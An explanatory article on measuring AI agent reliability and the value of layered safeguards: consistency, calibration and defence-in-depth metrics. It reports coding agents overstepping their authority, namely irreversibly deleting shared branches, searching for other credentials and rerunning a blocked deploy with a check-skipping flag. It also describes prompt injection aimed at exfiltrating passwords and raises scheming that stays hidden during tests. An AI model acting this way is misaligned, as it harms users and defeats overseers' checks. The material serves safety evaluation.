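# Measuring how predictably AI agents fail and how much layered defences reduce the risk

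## What are agent failures and layered defences, and why measure them?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to finish a task. The tools may include a command line, a web browser, a file system or a company database, and the agent can use them to change things in the world as well as to get information. Someone can read a chatbot's bad answer and discard it, but an agent's error may have taken effect before anyone looks. For this reason, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, consider agents' failures potentially more harmful than those of systems that only produce text or images. Their report surveys research on general-purpose AI and was guided by over 100 experts.

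Developers respond by placing technical controls around the agent. Each control that can stop or contain a harmful action is a layer, and the layers that protect one agent form its stack. Defence in depth means using several layers so that one can catch what another misses. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) takes the principle from nuclear reactor safety and cybersecurity, and notes similar approaches in aviation, chemical plants, biosecurity and the design of nuclear weapons. In all these fields, failure is costly, the systems are complex and the threats are uncertain.

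Whether an agent is safe enough to use depends largely on two things we can try to measure: how predictable its failures are, and how much its layers of defence reduce the risk, individually and together.

### A coding agent at work

A programmer might ask a coding agent to clean up a project's old branches (parallel versions of the code that colleagues may have worked on) and then put the current version into service. The sequence of actions the agent takes in one run is called its trajectory, and much can go wrong along it. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, keeps an internal log of such misbehaviour, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several cases adapted from that log.

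In one of them, a user gave this instruction, to clean up old branches. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out a group by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The instruction was ambiguous, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, but the agent chose the deletion that nobody could reverse.

Suppose the programmer's agent gets past this point and a tool then returns an authentication error. The error itself is harmless, but one agent in the log responded by beginning to search environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens, which might have belonged to a different job. When a pre-check stopped another agent's deploy command, that agent ran the command again with a flag that skips the check. Both agents pursued the right goal but exceeded their authority. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour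 and distinguishes it from honest mistakes about an action's reach, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy.

The agent may also look up the error message on the web and land on a page with a hidden instruction, such as one to send the project's password file to an outside address. This is called prompt injection. Bengio and colleagues consider it particularly hard to defend against because the attack arrives in content that neither the user nor the developer controls. Unlike in the other cases, there is also an attacker who can reword the instruction and try again.

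A failure mode is a distinct way in which an agent goes wrong. Telling failure modes apart matters for defence because a layer that handles one well may do nothing against another.

### The layers around the agent

Training is the first defence. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests and, in adversarial training, to withstand attacks they construct. Because this happens long before the task, it can't account for the programmer's project or what the programmer meant. Training can make harmful attempts rarer, but attackers keep finding inputs it did not cover.

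An input filter inspects what the agent receives from the user or from tools. In Claude Code, a filter scans files, web pages and command output, and adds a warning to any passage that resembles an attempt to hijack the agent, but still lets the passage through. Such a filter can reduce the risk from the hidden instruction on the web page, but it wouldn't have prevented the deletion of the branches, because that case involved no hostile text.

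Permission rules check the actions an agent proposes. They make up the rule layer, which matches fixed patterns in those actions and uses no model. Claude Code's rules let the agent read and search files, and edit files within the project, without further checks. Shell commands and web requests go on to the next layer. Rules are fast and give the same result every time, but they apply literally. A rule that lets the agent run any Python script lets it do nearly anything, so Anthropic suspends such blanket permissions in the mode that relies on automatic checks. It acknowledges that its list of them will be incomplete.

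An LLM judge is a language model that reads a proposed action or output and returns a verdict on it. Unlike a fixed pattern, it can compare the action with the request. Claude Code's judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the verdict, and tool results because they may contain injected text. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, it accepted "Clean up the PR" (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

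Human approval shows the proposed command to someone who knows what they asked for and can stop anything they understand. Its weakness is that people may not pay close attention. Claude Code's users accept 93% of the approval prompts. Most of those actions were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how often users approve dangerous ones, but Anthropic also describes users who stop looking closely at what they approve. Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to trust a system more than its record warrants. They add that many decisions come too fast for a person to review.

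A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the agent can affect. It works without evaluating the agent's actions or intentions, because a deletion inside the sandbox destroys only a copy. But isolation also makes the agent less useful. The programmer's agent has to reach the shared server to do its job, and a mistaken command can use whatever access the programmer gives the agent for that purpose.

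Monitoring and recovery are the last layers. A monitor can check the whole trajectory for patterns that no single action reveals. Claude Code stops the agent and calls in the user after three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session. Recovery means undoing the damage, for example by restoring a branch from a backup, but some damage, such as a leaked password, cannot be undone. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safeguards for AI systems that learn to predict their surroundings, treats detection and recovery as separate functions and cautions that successful detection does not prove recovery.

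### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

Four numbers describe how such layers perform. The base rate is how often harmful actions occur before any layer acts. A layer's miss rate (or false-negative rate) is the share of harmful actions that it lets through, and its false-alarm rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. The joint miss rate is the share of harmful actions that every layer in the stack lets through.

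Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful and 9,900 harmless, so that the base rate is 1%. An experimenter runs a rule layer and an LLM judge on all of them, with these invented results:

| | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, let through | Miss rate | Harmless, blocked | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 60 | 40 | 40% | 99 | 1% |
| LLM judge | 80 | 20 | 20% | 198 | 2% |
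| Both together | 85 | 15 | 15% (joint) | 297 | 3% |

The combined defence blocks an action if either layer flags it. Compared with the judge alone, it stops five more harmful actions, 85 in total, but raises 99 more false alarms.

Fewer than a quarter of the 382 actions that the stack blocks are harmful, even though the false-alarm rate is only 3%, because the base rate of harmful actions is low. If harmful actions were ten times rarer and the layers worked just as well, the stack would catch eight or nine of them and raise about 300 false alarms, and the person reviewing the alarms would soon learn to dismiss them.

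Published figures of this kind exist for some products. Anthropic reports that its judge had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, and a miss rate of 17% on 52 overeager actions from real sessions. A 17% miss rate on 52 actions is about nine misses, and one more or one fewer would change the rate by about two percentage points.

### From counts to risk

A miss rate treats all misses alike, and a botched comment in the code is plainly a different matter from a wiped customer database. The usual remedy is to define risk as probability times severity. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, an engineering textbook, calls this product the expected damage and measures it in units such as euros per year. For an agent with a stack of layers it becomes

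expected damage per action = base rate × joint miss rate × average damage of a harmful action that gets through.

If that average is €2,000, the expected damage from the agent in the table is 0.01 × 0.15 × €2,000 = €3 per action. Without any layers, and with the same average, it would be €20 per action.

Many writers trace the modern definition of risk to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, but the two authors in fact call "probability times consequence" misleading. The product gives the same value to a frequent small loss and a rare enormous one. An agent that wastes €10 in one run out of ten has an expected damage of €1 per run. So does an agent that destroys €1 million of data in one run out of a million, and few people would be indifferent between them. Kaplan and Garrick define risk as a whole list of triplets,

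R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N,

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ its consequence. The list answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. The product remains handy for comparing two stacks on many routine actions. For rare disasters one needs the list.

Kaplan and Garrick also count awareness as a safeguard, because a hole in the road around the corner poses less risk to a driver who knows about it. Predictability is therefore valuable apart from any layer of defence. A programmer who knows that an agent treats "clean up" as permission to delete shared branches can word the request differently, or withhold the agent's access to the server for that job.

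### Slices with holes

The standard picture of defence in depth comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents. As Perneger (2005) describes it in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a series of barriers stands between a hazard and its victim, like slices of Swiss cheese in a row. Every slice has holes that open and close at random. Harm occurs when the holes in all the slices line up and the hazard passes through.

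Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives their joint miss rate if the layers miss independently, meaning that the position of the holes in one slice has nothing to do with their position in the next. For the two layers in the table, this gives 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08, or 8%. The measured rate was 15%, because the harmful actions that escaped the rules were also harder for the judge to catch. The same problem occurs in health care. *Swiss cheese model*, a glossary entry from the US health agency AHRQ, says that the slices there line up more often than they would if the holes were independent, and it calls the simultaneous failure of several protections a common failure mode. Experiments are needed to measure how much such correlated misses weaken layered AI safeguards. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends that safeguards rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one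 corrupted component cannot defeat them all.

Even specialists draw different advice from the Swiss cheese model. Perneger surveyed 85 people, mostly from health-care quality work, who called themselves familiar with the model, and asked how to make a system safer in its terms. Seventy-six chose plugging a hole, and 27 chose adding a slice, which fits the model just as well. The sample was self-selected, but the result is a little awkward for defence in depth, which relies on adding slices.

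### What is known about layered safeguards for AI

Bengio and colleagues also include a Swiss cheese diagram. They recommend layers of independent safeguards, such as a safety-trained model with input and output filters and a monitor on top, and judge that layering can offer much stronger protection than any one flawed technique. They compare this to controlling infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing work well together though none is fully effective alone. The analogy makes the benefit of layering plausible but doesn't establish its size.

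Their findings on individual safeguards are mixed. They rate content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse but vulnerable to some attacks, and they find that current techniques lower agents' failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. They also say that a key difficulty for policymakers is the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across the varied real uses of AI, and that wide differences in how much developers disclose make this problem worse. AI companies' published safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, whereas aviation and nuclear power use them.

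Their evidence ends in December 2025, so the figures will date quickly, but the reasons for the gap should stay relevant for longer. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out that developers build and release models so quickly that there is little time to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data. Attackers also change their methods. In developers' own tests, prompt injection succeeded less often over time, but it still worked about half the time when the attacker had ten attempts.

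### Why a success score is not enough

Developers usually compare agents by a success score, the share of benchmark tasks an agent completes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this score does not show whether an agent behaves the same way across runs, withstands small changes in its conditions, fails predictably, and keeps its errors within bounds. They replaced it with twelve metrics, applied them to 15 models on two benchmarks, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

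Two agents can both complete 90 out of 100 tasks but differ in how predictably they fail. One might fail the same ten tasks in every run, all of them involving database changes, so its owner can give those tasks to a person. The other might fail a different ten each time, so its owner can't tell which tasks to reassign unless the agent's stated confidence happens to be lower on the ones it fails.

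A benchmark that checks only the finished work also doesn't measure the harm that layered defences prevent. If an agent fixes a bug but copies the project's passwords to an outside server along the way, the run still counts as a success. Adding defences that block the copying may lower the score if they also block a few harmless commands the agent needed.

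## What makes a failure predictable, and does an agent fail the same way twice?

People call an agent's failures predictable in at least four senses. Take the coding agent that read "clean up old branches" as permission to delete branches on a shared server. Its failure is repeatable if the agent makes the same mistake every time it gets that instruction. The failure is foreseeable if the programmer or the agent can tell beforehand that this particular job is likely to go wrong. It is of a known kind if the developers had already listed deleting shared data among the agent's failure modes. And the agent has a steady failure rate if it fails at, say, two cleanup jobs in a hundred this month and two in a hundred next month, whichever jobs those are.

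None of these properties guarantees the others. A roulette wheel lands on zero at a steady rate, but nobody can predict the next spin. A steady failure rate could be enough for an insurer covering thousands of agents. A programmer about to give an agent one job needs to predict whether that job will fail, and whoever writes the permission rules needs to have anticipated the kind of failure. Repeatability matters most to testers, because a mistake that occurs on every run shows up in the first test. It is also the simplest of the four to measure, by running the same task several times and comparing the results.

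### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two agents each complete 80% of a benchmark's tasks. Agent A always fails the same fifth and completes the rest. Agent B has a one-in-five chance of failing each task.

Rabanser and colleagues separate such agents with a score they call outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds on a task in a share p of its runs, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by that peak and subtracting the result from one gives

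outcome consistency on one task = 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. For agent A, p is 1 on four-fifths of the tasks and 0 on the others. Both values give (2p − 1)² = 1, so the score is 1.0. For agent B, p is 0.8 everywhere and the score is 0.6² = 0.36.

If a customer gives agent B the same request on five different days, the probability that it succeeds every time is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Agent A either succeeds all five times or fails all five. Over the whole benchmark, agent A completes 80% of the tasks on all five attempts, and agent B only 33%. The ranking reverses if a task counts as completed when at least one of the five attempts succeeds, because agent B then scores 99.97% (1 − 0.2⁵) and agent A still scores 80%. Researchers call this lenient measure pass@k and the strict one pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. A wide gap between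 the two is a sign of an inconsistent agent.

| Success rate on a task | Outcome consistency | Five successes in a row | Ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.00 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 95% | 90% |

The last two columns assume that one run doesn't affect the next, which would be false for an agent that keeps notes between jobs. By the same arithmetic, an agent that deletes shared branches in one run out of five will get through a five-run test without deleting any about a third of the time, so testers can miss the problem.

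### The path and the cost

An agent can reach the same outcome in two runs through different actions. This complicates audits, because a reviewer who has checked one successful run cannot assume the agent will act the same way in the next. Rabanser and colleagues therefore compare trajectories as well as outcomes, in two ways.

One comparison ignores the order of the actions. It turns each run into a distribution over types of action and computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distributions P and Q of two runs:

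JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q).

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another, and M is the average of the two runs' action distributions. The result is 0 if both runs use the same mix of actions. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 if they have no type of action in common. The consistency score is one minus the average result over all pairs of runs.

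The other comparison accounts for order. It takes the edit distance (the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other) and divides it by the length of the longer sequence. Suppose a coding agent's first run goes read, read, edit, test, and its second goes test, read, edit, read. The runs have the same mix of actions, so the order-free score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions in four positions, so the order-sensitive score is 0.5.

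Princeton's *Methodology*, a web page that documents an earlier version of the metrics, restricts both comparisons to successful runs, on the grounds that failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons. The scores therefore show only whether an agent succeeds in the same way twice. Finding out whether it fails in the same way twice would require comparing failed runs, to see, for example, whether the agent deleted the branch each time or deleted it once and leaked a password the next time.

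Resource consistency measures how much an agent's use of money, time and tool calls varies between runs. The score is e^(−x), where x is the standard deviation across runs divided by the mean, averaged over the resources. If that average is 0.5, the score is about 0.61. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) on one run and 50,000 on an identical request. Its owner can't budget for it, even if its results are good.

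### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues took their idea of reliability from safety engineering. They reviewed standards and practices in aviation, nuclear power, railways, car-making and process control, and found that engineers in all five fields care about the four properties that a success score doesn't measure, from repeatable behaviour to limits on the damage a failure causes. For example, flight-critical software has to run deterministically, and railway signals must never allow conflicting train movements.

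They acknowledge that their metrics are a stopgap for comparing agents today. They did not use the classical definition of reliability, the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, because it needs an agreed notion of failure, a known distribution of tasks and a bounded set of operating conditions. They think none of these exists yet for AI agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, and it may meet web pages and tools that nobody listed when designing it.

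The version of the study that Rabanser and colleagues published at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 multi-step questions that involve web browsing, code and files. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. An earlier audit by other researchers found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26.

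Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero where the provider allowed it. At that setting, rounding differences in parallel computation and the load on the provider's servers still change the output. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have no such setting and ran at their defaults. Developers often use a higher temperature because it can improve accuracy, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use than in these tests.

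*New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on the preprint, reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75% for the 14 models they had then tested, but those figures came from a faulty formula.

### How the first formula went wrong

The original score for one task was

1 − s²/(p(1 − p)),

clipped to lie between 0 and 1. Here s² is the sample variance, which divides the squared deviations by one less than the number of runs, K. Statisticians use that divisor when they want to infer the variance of a larger population from a few observations. For pass-or-fail outcomes it makes s² equal to K/(K − 1) times p(1 − p). With five runs, the ratio in the formula is therefore 1.25 for every task with mixed outcomes, the score is −0.25, and clipping turns it into zero. A task that the agent completed four times out of five got the same zero as one it completed twice.

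Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public results page, credits four readers with spotting the mistake and gives (2p − 1)² as the replacement. It attributes the mistake to the divisor, but dividing by K instead would have made the ratio exactly 1, and mixed tasks would still have scored zero. The new formula works because it also compares the variance with a fixed 0.25 instead of p(1 − p), which equals the variance for pass-or-fail outcomes.

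The old numbers measure the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Agent B would have scored about 0.33 on this measure.

The corrected score describes only the five runs observed, and on average it overstates the agent's true score. Agent B's true score is 0.36, but five-run tests of it would average about 0.49. An agent that tossed a coin on every task would average 0.2 rather than 0. The score also depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent that succeeds on 99% of its runs, or on 1%, will score at least 0.96 however its failures are distributed across tasks.

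### What the corrected scores show

In the Princeton table, outcome consistency runs from 0.55 to 0.87, and Rabanser and colleagues call it low across all models. The four most accurate agents, which succeed on 75% to 80% of their runs, score between 0.81 and 0.87, much closer to agent A than to agent B. Even a score of 0.85 means that the agent both succeeded and failed in five attempts on between 16% and 23% of the tasks, since each task with mixed results loses either 0.64 or 0.96 of a point. Mixed results on one task in five may be tolerable for a research assistant whose answers someone checks, but an airline that grants a refund to one customer and refuses it to another in the same position invites complaints and possibly lawsuits.

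All 15 agents were more consistent in their mix of actions than in the order they took them, by 0.09 to 0.19. They tend to pick similar tools from run to run but use them in a different order. Costs also varied between runs, especially on GAIA, where the open web gives agents more possible routes through a task.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that more capable models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task, but they did not test this explanation. Some models became more consistent on the hardest GAIA questions, probably because they failed them every time.

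The final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and blocked some of the ways agents could get GAIA's answers. All the new models were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors. Their overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and the quality of the agent's stated confidence, rose slightly on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

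Two benchmarks are a narrow base for claims about agents in general. Each model also ran in a single scaffold, the program that gives it tools and passes it the results, and another scaffold might produce a different profile. A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, an open peer review site, asks whether the twelve metrics overlap, which would make the overall score count the same property twice. Overlap would matter less for outcome consistency alone, the most relevant metric for whether an agent repeats its failures.

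### Systematic errors and scattered ones

Outcome consistency is based only on whether an agent passes or fails a task, so an agent that fails in five different ways scores the same as one that makes the same mistake five times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use a finer-grained measure in *The Hot Mess of AI*, which came out of a research fellowship at Anthropic. They wanted to know whether very capable future AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a goal nobody intended or by behaving erratically.

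They split a model's error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the right answer, so a model that always picks the same wrong option in a multiple-choice test has only bias. Variance is the scatter of individual attempts around that average, and it is high when the model picks a different option each time. Statisticians usually measure variance by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead run one trained model repeatedly on the same question, at least 30 times in most experiments, varying the random seed and sometimes the worked examples in the prompt. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error.

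If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, with 1 as the target, Agent B averages 0.8, so its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04, its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and its total error is 0.20. Its error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, 0.16/0.20 = 0.8. Agent A has no variance on any task, so its error-incoherence is 0. The paper's coding experiment also uses squared error, with one entry for each test the agent's code must pass. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measure bias and variance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Bias is the divergence between the correct answer and the model's average distribution over the options, and variance is the mean divergence between that average and the individual attempts.

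The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, SWE-bench (in which an agent repairs real software) and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. On one of the AI-risk questions, Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every attempt.

The clearest result is that variance made up a larger part of the error on questions where a model reasoned longer or took more actions. Because these questions tend to be harder, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that took longer than the median for that question varied more than the shorter ones, but accuracy was about the same in both groups.

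Among the Qwen3 models, error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions but rose on the hardest, though the researchers call the rise noisy. They also trained small models of various sizes to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, apparently learning the right target sooner than they learned to reach it consistently.

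Averaging E of o4-mini's attempts at the science questions cut the variance to roughly 1/E of its former size but did not change the bias. This method is harder to apply to actions than to answers, because each action changes the situation and many cannot be undone. To average 32 attempts to delete a branch, for example, one would have to start each attempt from a fresh copy of the server. Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up over a trajectory for the same reason, but their experiments do not establish the mechanism.

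### What critics made of it

The paper by Hägele and colleagues and its accompanying blog post drew sharp criticism on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM objects that "incoherence" suggests a muddled mind, when it measures only the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would therefore count as extremely incoherent, although it rarely errs, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

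The arithmetic for agent B supports him. For a single pass-or-fail outcome, error-incoherence equals the success rate, so an agent that fails once in a hundred runs scores 0.99. The score describes the remaining failures but doesn't measure how many there are. Hägele and colleagues note that a model can have lower error and higher error-incoherence at the same time.

A member of the research team conceded much of this in the comments on RobertM's post and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein, another author, apologised for sloppiness in the blog post but defended the paper. He accepts that the broken model counts as coherent. For the model that rarely errs, he would prefer the few errors to be scattered, because any unintended goal it pursued would then differ between runs.

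They also disagree about the effect of model size. RobertM argues that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones, and that the paper plays this down. Sohl-Dickstein answers that intelligence and incoherence rose together in two of the three settings the paper compares. In one of those two, models imitated an optimiser. The other was a survey in which people ranked the intelligence and coherence of AI models, humans, other living things and organisations. Only the third setting tested language models on questions, and its results were mixed, so the evidence gives little support to a forecast about far more capable systems.

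The finding about length has held up better. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* proposes that it may reflect the questions more than the models, because a short chain of plausible reasoning can justify only a few of the answer options, while a longer one can justify more. That would explain the scatter in long attempts without any loss of control by the model. The critique still accepts the correlation between length and scatter, which is the useful part for someone who has to rely on an agent. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* raises the more practical objection that the single measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

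RobertM adds that the paper nearly assumes that AI systems won't scheme against their developers. Sohl-Dickstein replies that scheming would appear in the data as bias, since a scheming system would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. This is true if the system schemes during the tests, but if it behaved well until they were over, it would make no errors from which to measure bias.

### Wrong every time

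An agent can be consistent and still perform badly. The consistency score, (2p − 1)², is 1, its maximum, for an agent that fails every task on every run. In the Princeton table, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeds on 16.7% of its runs but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80. The agent with the lowest consistency, 0.55, succeeds about half the time. An airline agent that wrongly refuses every bereavement refund is more consistent than one that wrongly refuses some of them, and does more harm.

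Consistency isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues mention brainstorming, where a tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless. They also warn that an agent could be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing aims its user doesn't share.

Consistency does affect the choice of remedy. Rerunning agent B after a failure cuts its failure rate from 20% to 4%, provided that someone notices the failure and the first attempt did no lasting damage. Rerunning agent A doesn't help, so its owner has to hand the fifth of tasks it fails to a person. To do that, the owner has to recognise those tasks when they arrive, but a new task has no earlier runs to check.

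## Can a failure be foreseen before or during a task?

Even when an agent's job is new, a programmer can look for warnings of failure in the agent's estimate of its own chances, in features of the job that went with failure in the past, such as its length, and in the agent's first few actions. Each of these gives a forecast, usually a probability of success. Before trusting one, the programmer needs to know how accurate such forecasts have been.

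### Scoring a forecast

An agent attempts ten cleanup jobs and states its confidence in each. It states 90% on five jobs and completes all five. It states 70% on the other five and completes three. Overall, it completes 80% of the jobs, which equals its average confidence.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed success rate. To measure it, researchers group the jobs into bins by confidence, take the gap between confidence and success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

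calibration error = Σ (n_b/N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|.

Bin b holds n_b of the N jobs, with success rate ȳ_b and mean confidence c̄_b. The agent was underconfident in one bin (90% confidence, 100% success) and overconfident in the other (70% confidence, 60% success). Both gaps are 0.10, so the calibration error is 0.10, even though the overall mean confidence equals the overall success rate.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates the tasks that succeed from those that fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, with ties counting half. For example, eight successes and two failures make 16 pairs. If the success has the higher confidence in ten pairs and the other six are tied, AUROC is (10 + 3)/16, or 0.81. Confidence that carries no information about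 the outcome gives 0.5.

The Brier score combines the two properties. If cᵢ is the confidence on job i, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

Brier score = 1 − (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

Most textbooks leave out the "1 −" and treat low values as good, but Princeton's tracker includes it, so higher scores are better. The ten squared errors add up to 1.30, so their mean is 0.13 and the score is 0.87. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

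Two other agents with eight successes and two failures score very differently:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five successes, 70% on the rest | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 80% on every job | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 30% on every success, 20% on every failure | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Suppose that checking a job costs €5 and an unchecked failure costs €40. Checking then pays whenever the chance of failure exceeds 5/40, or confidence is below 87.5%. With the first agent, the owner checks the five jobs at 70% and catches both failures for €25. The second agent is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every job the same confidence, so the owner has to check all ten for €50. The third agent is badly calibrated, but an owner who has learnt from past jobs that those rated 20% tend to fail can check only two jobs for €10. Past results can correct poor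 calibration, but they can't help the owner pick out the risky jobs if the agent's confidence doesn't already distinguish them from the safe ones.

### What an agent's own confidence is worth

Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it had finished a task, with access to the full record of the run. The prompt told the agent to consider whether it had met errors and whether the task was ambiguous. The rating therefore tests whether an agent can recognise a failure afterwards more than whether it can foresee one. The user of a research assistant can still hold back a doubtful answer, but the airline agent has already changed the booking by the time it reports low confidence.

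In Princeton's *Provider: Google*, Gemini 3.5 Flash has 80.0% accuracy over the two benchmarks but an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance. Sending its least confident jobs to a person for review would therefore work little better than choosing jobs at random.

Its Brier score of 0.81 looks respectable all the same. To judge that number, compare it with the agent that states 80% on every job. In general, an agent of accuracy a that always states a has a squared error of (1 − a)² on its successes and a² on its failures. The average is

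a(1 − a)² + (1 − a)a² = a(1 − a),

so its Brier score is 1 − a(1 − a). At 80% accuracy that comes to 0.84, better than Gemini 3.5 Flash, with no ability to tell one task from another.

The table below makes the same comparison for each benchmark separately. It also draws on Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA*, *GPT-5.5* and *GPT-5.2*. The calibration column gives one minus the calibration error, so higher is better throughout.

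| Agent | Benchmark | Accuracy | Calibration | AUROC | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 76.2% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
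| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | GAIA | 33.2% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | GAIA | 68.5% | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GAIA | 73.3% | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The GPT rows for GAIA follow from the averages over both benchmarks. The two Claude rows are the ones that fit Rabanser and colleagues' description, in which Opus 4.5 stands out for its good calibration on GAIA and Opus 4.7 is the only consistently under-confident model.

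On GAIA, only Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 clearly beat the constant forecast. GPT-5.2 matches it, and the other 12 agents do worse. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because the constant forecast requires knowing an agent's accuracy in advance. An agent can also lose to it while still having useful information. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks its answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, but it is so poorly calibrated that its Brier score is worse than the baseline's.

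### Does the score depend on accuracy?

Like outcome consistency, the Brier score depends partly on accuracy, despite what Rabanser and colleagues claim for their metrics. Its average squared error splits into three parts,

squared error = calibration term − resolution + a(1 − a),

where the calibration term averages the squared gaps between confidence and success rate, and resolution measures how far the success rates in the bins spread around the overall rate. In the ten-job example the parts are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.16, which gives the 0.13 found above. The last part depends on accuracy and nothing else. A constant forecaster whose accuracy rises from 50% to 80% goes from 0.75 to 0.84 without learning anything about which tasks it will fail.

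The calibration score can rise with accuracy in the same way. An agent that claims complete certainty on every task has calibration and Brier scores equal to its accuracy, and an AUROC of 0.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash comes close to this pattern on τ-bench, with 81% accuracy, a calibration score of 0.81, a Brier score of 0.82 and an AUROC of 0.52. So does the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 59% accuracy and corresponding scores of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.53. The newer model's calibration score is about 0.2 higher, but an agent that was always certain would have gained about as much from the same rise in accuracy.

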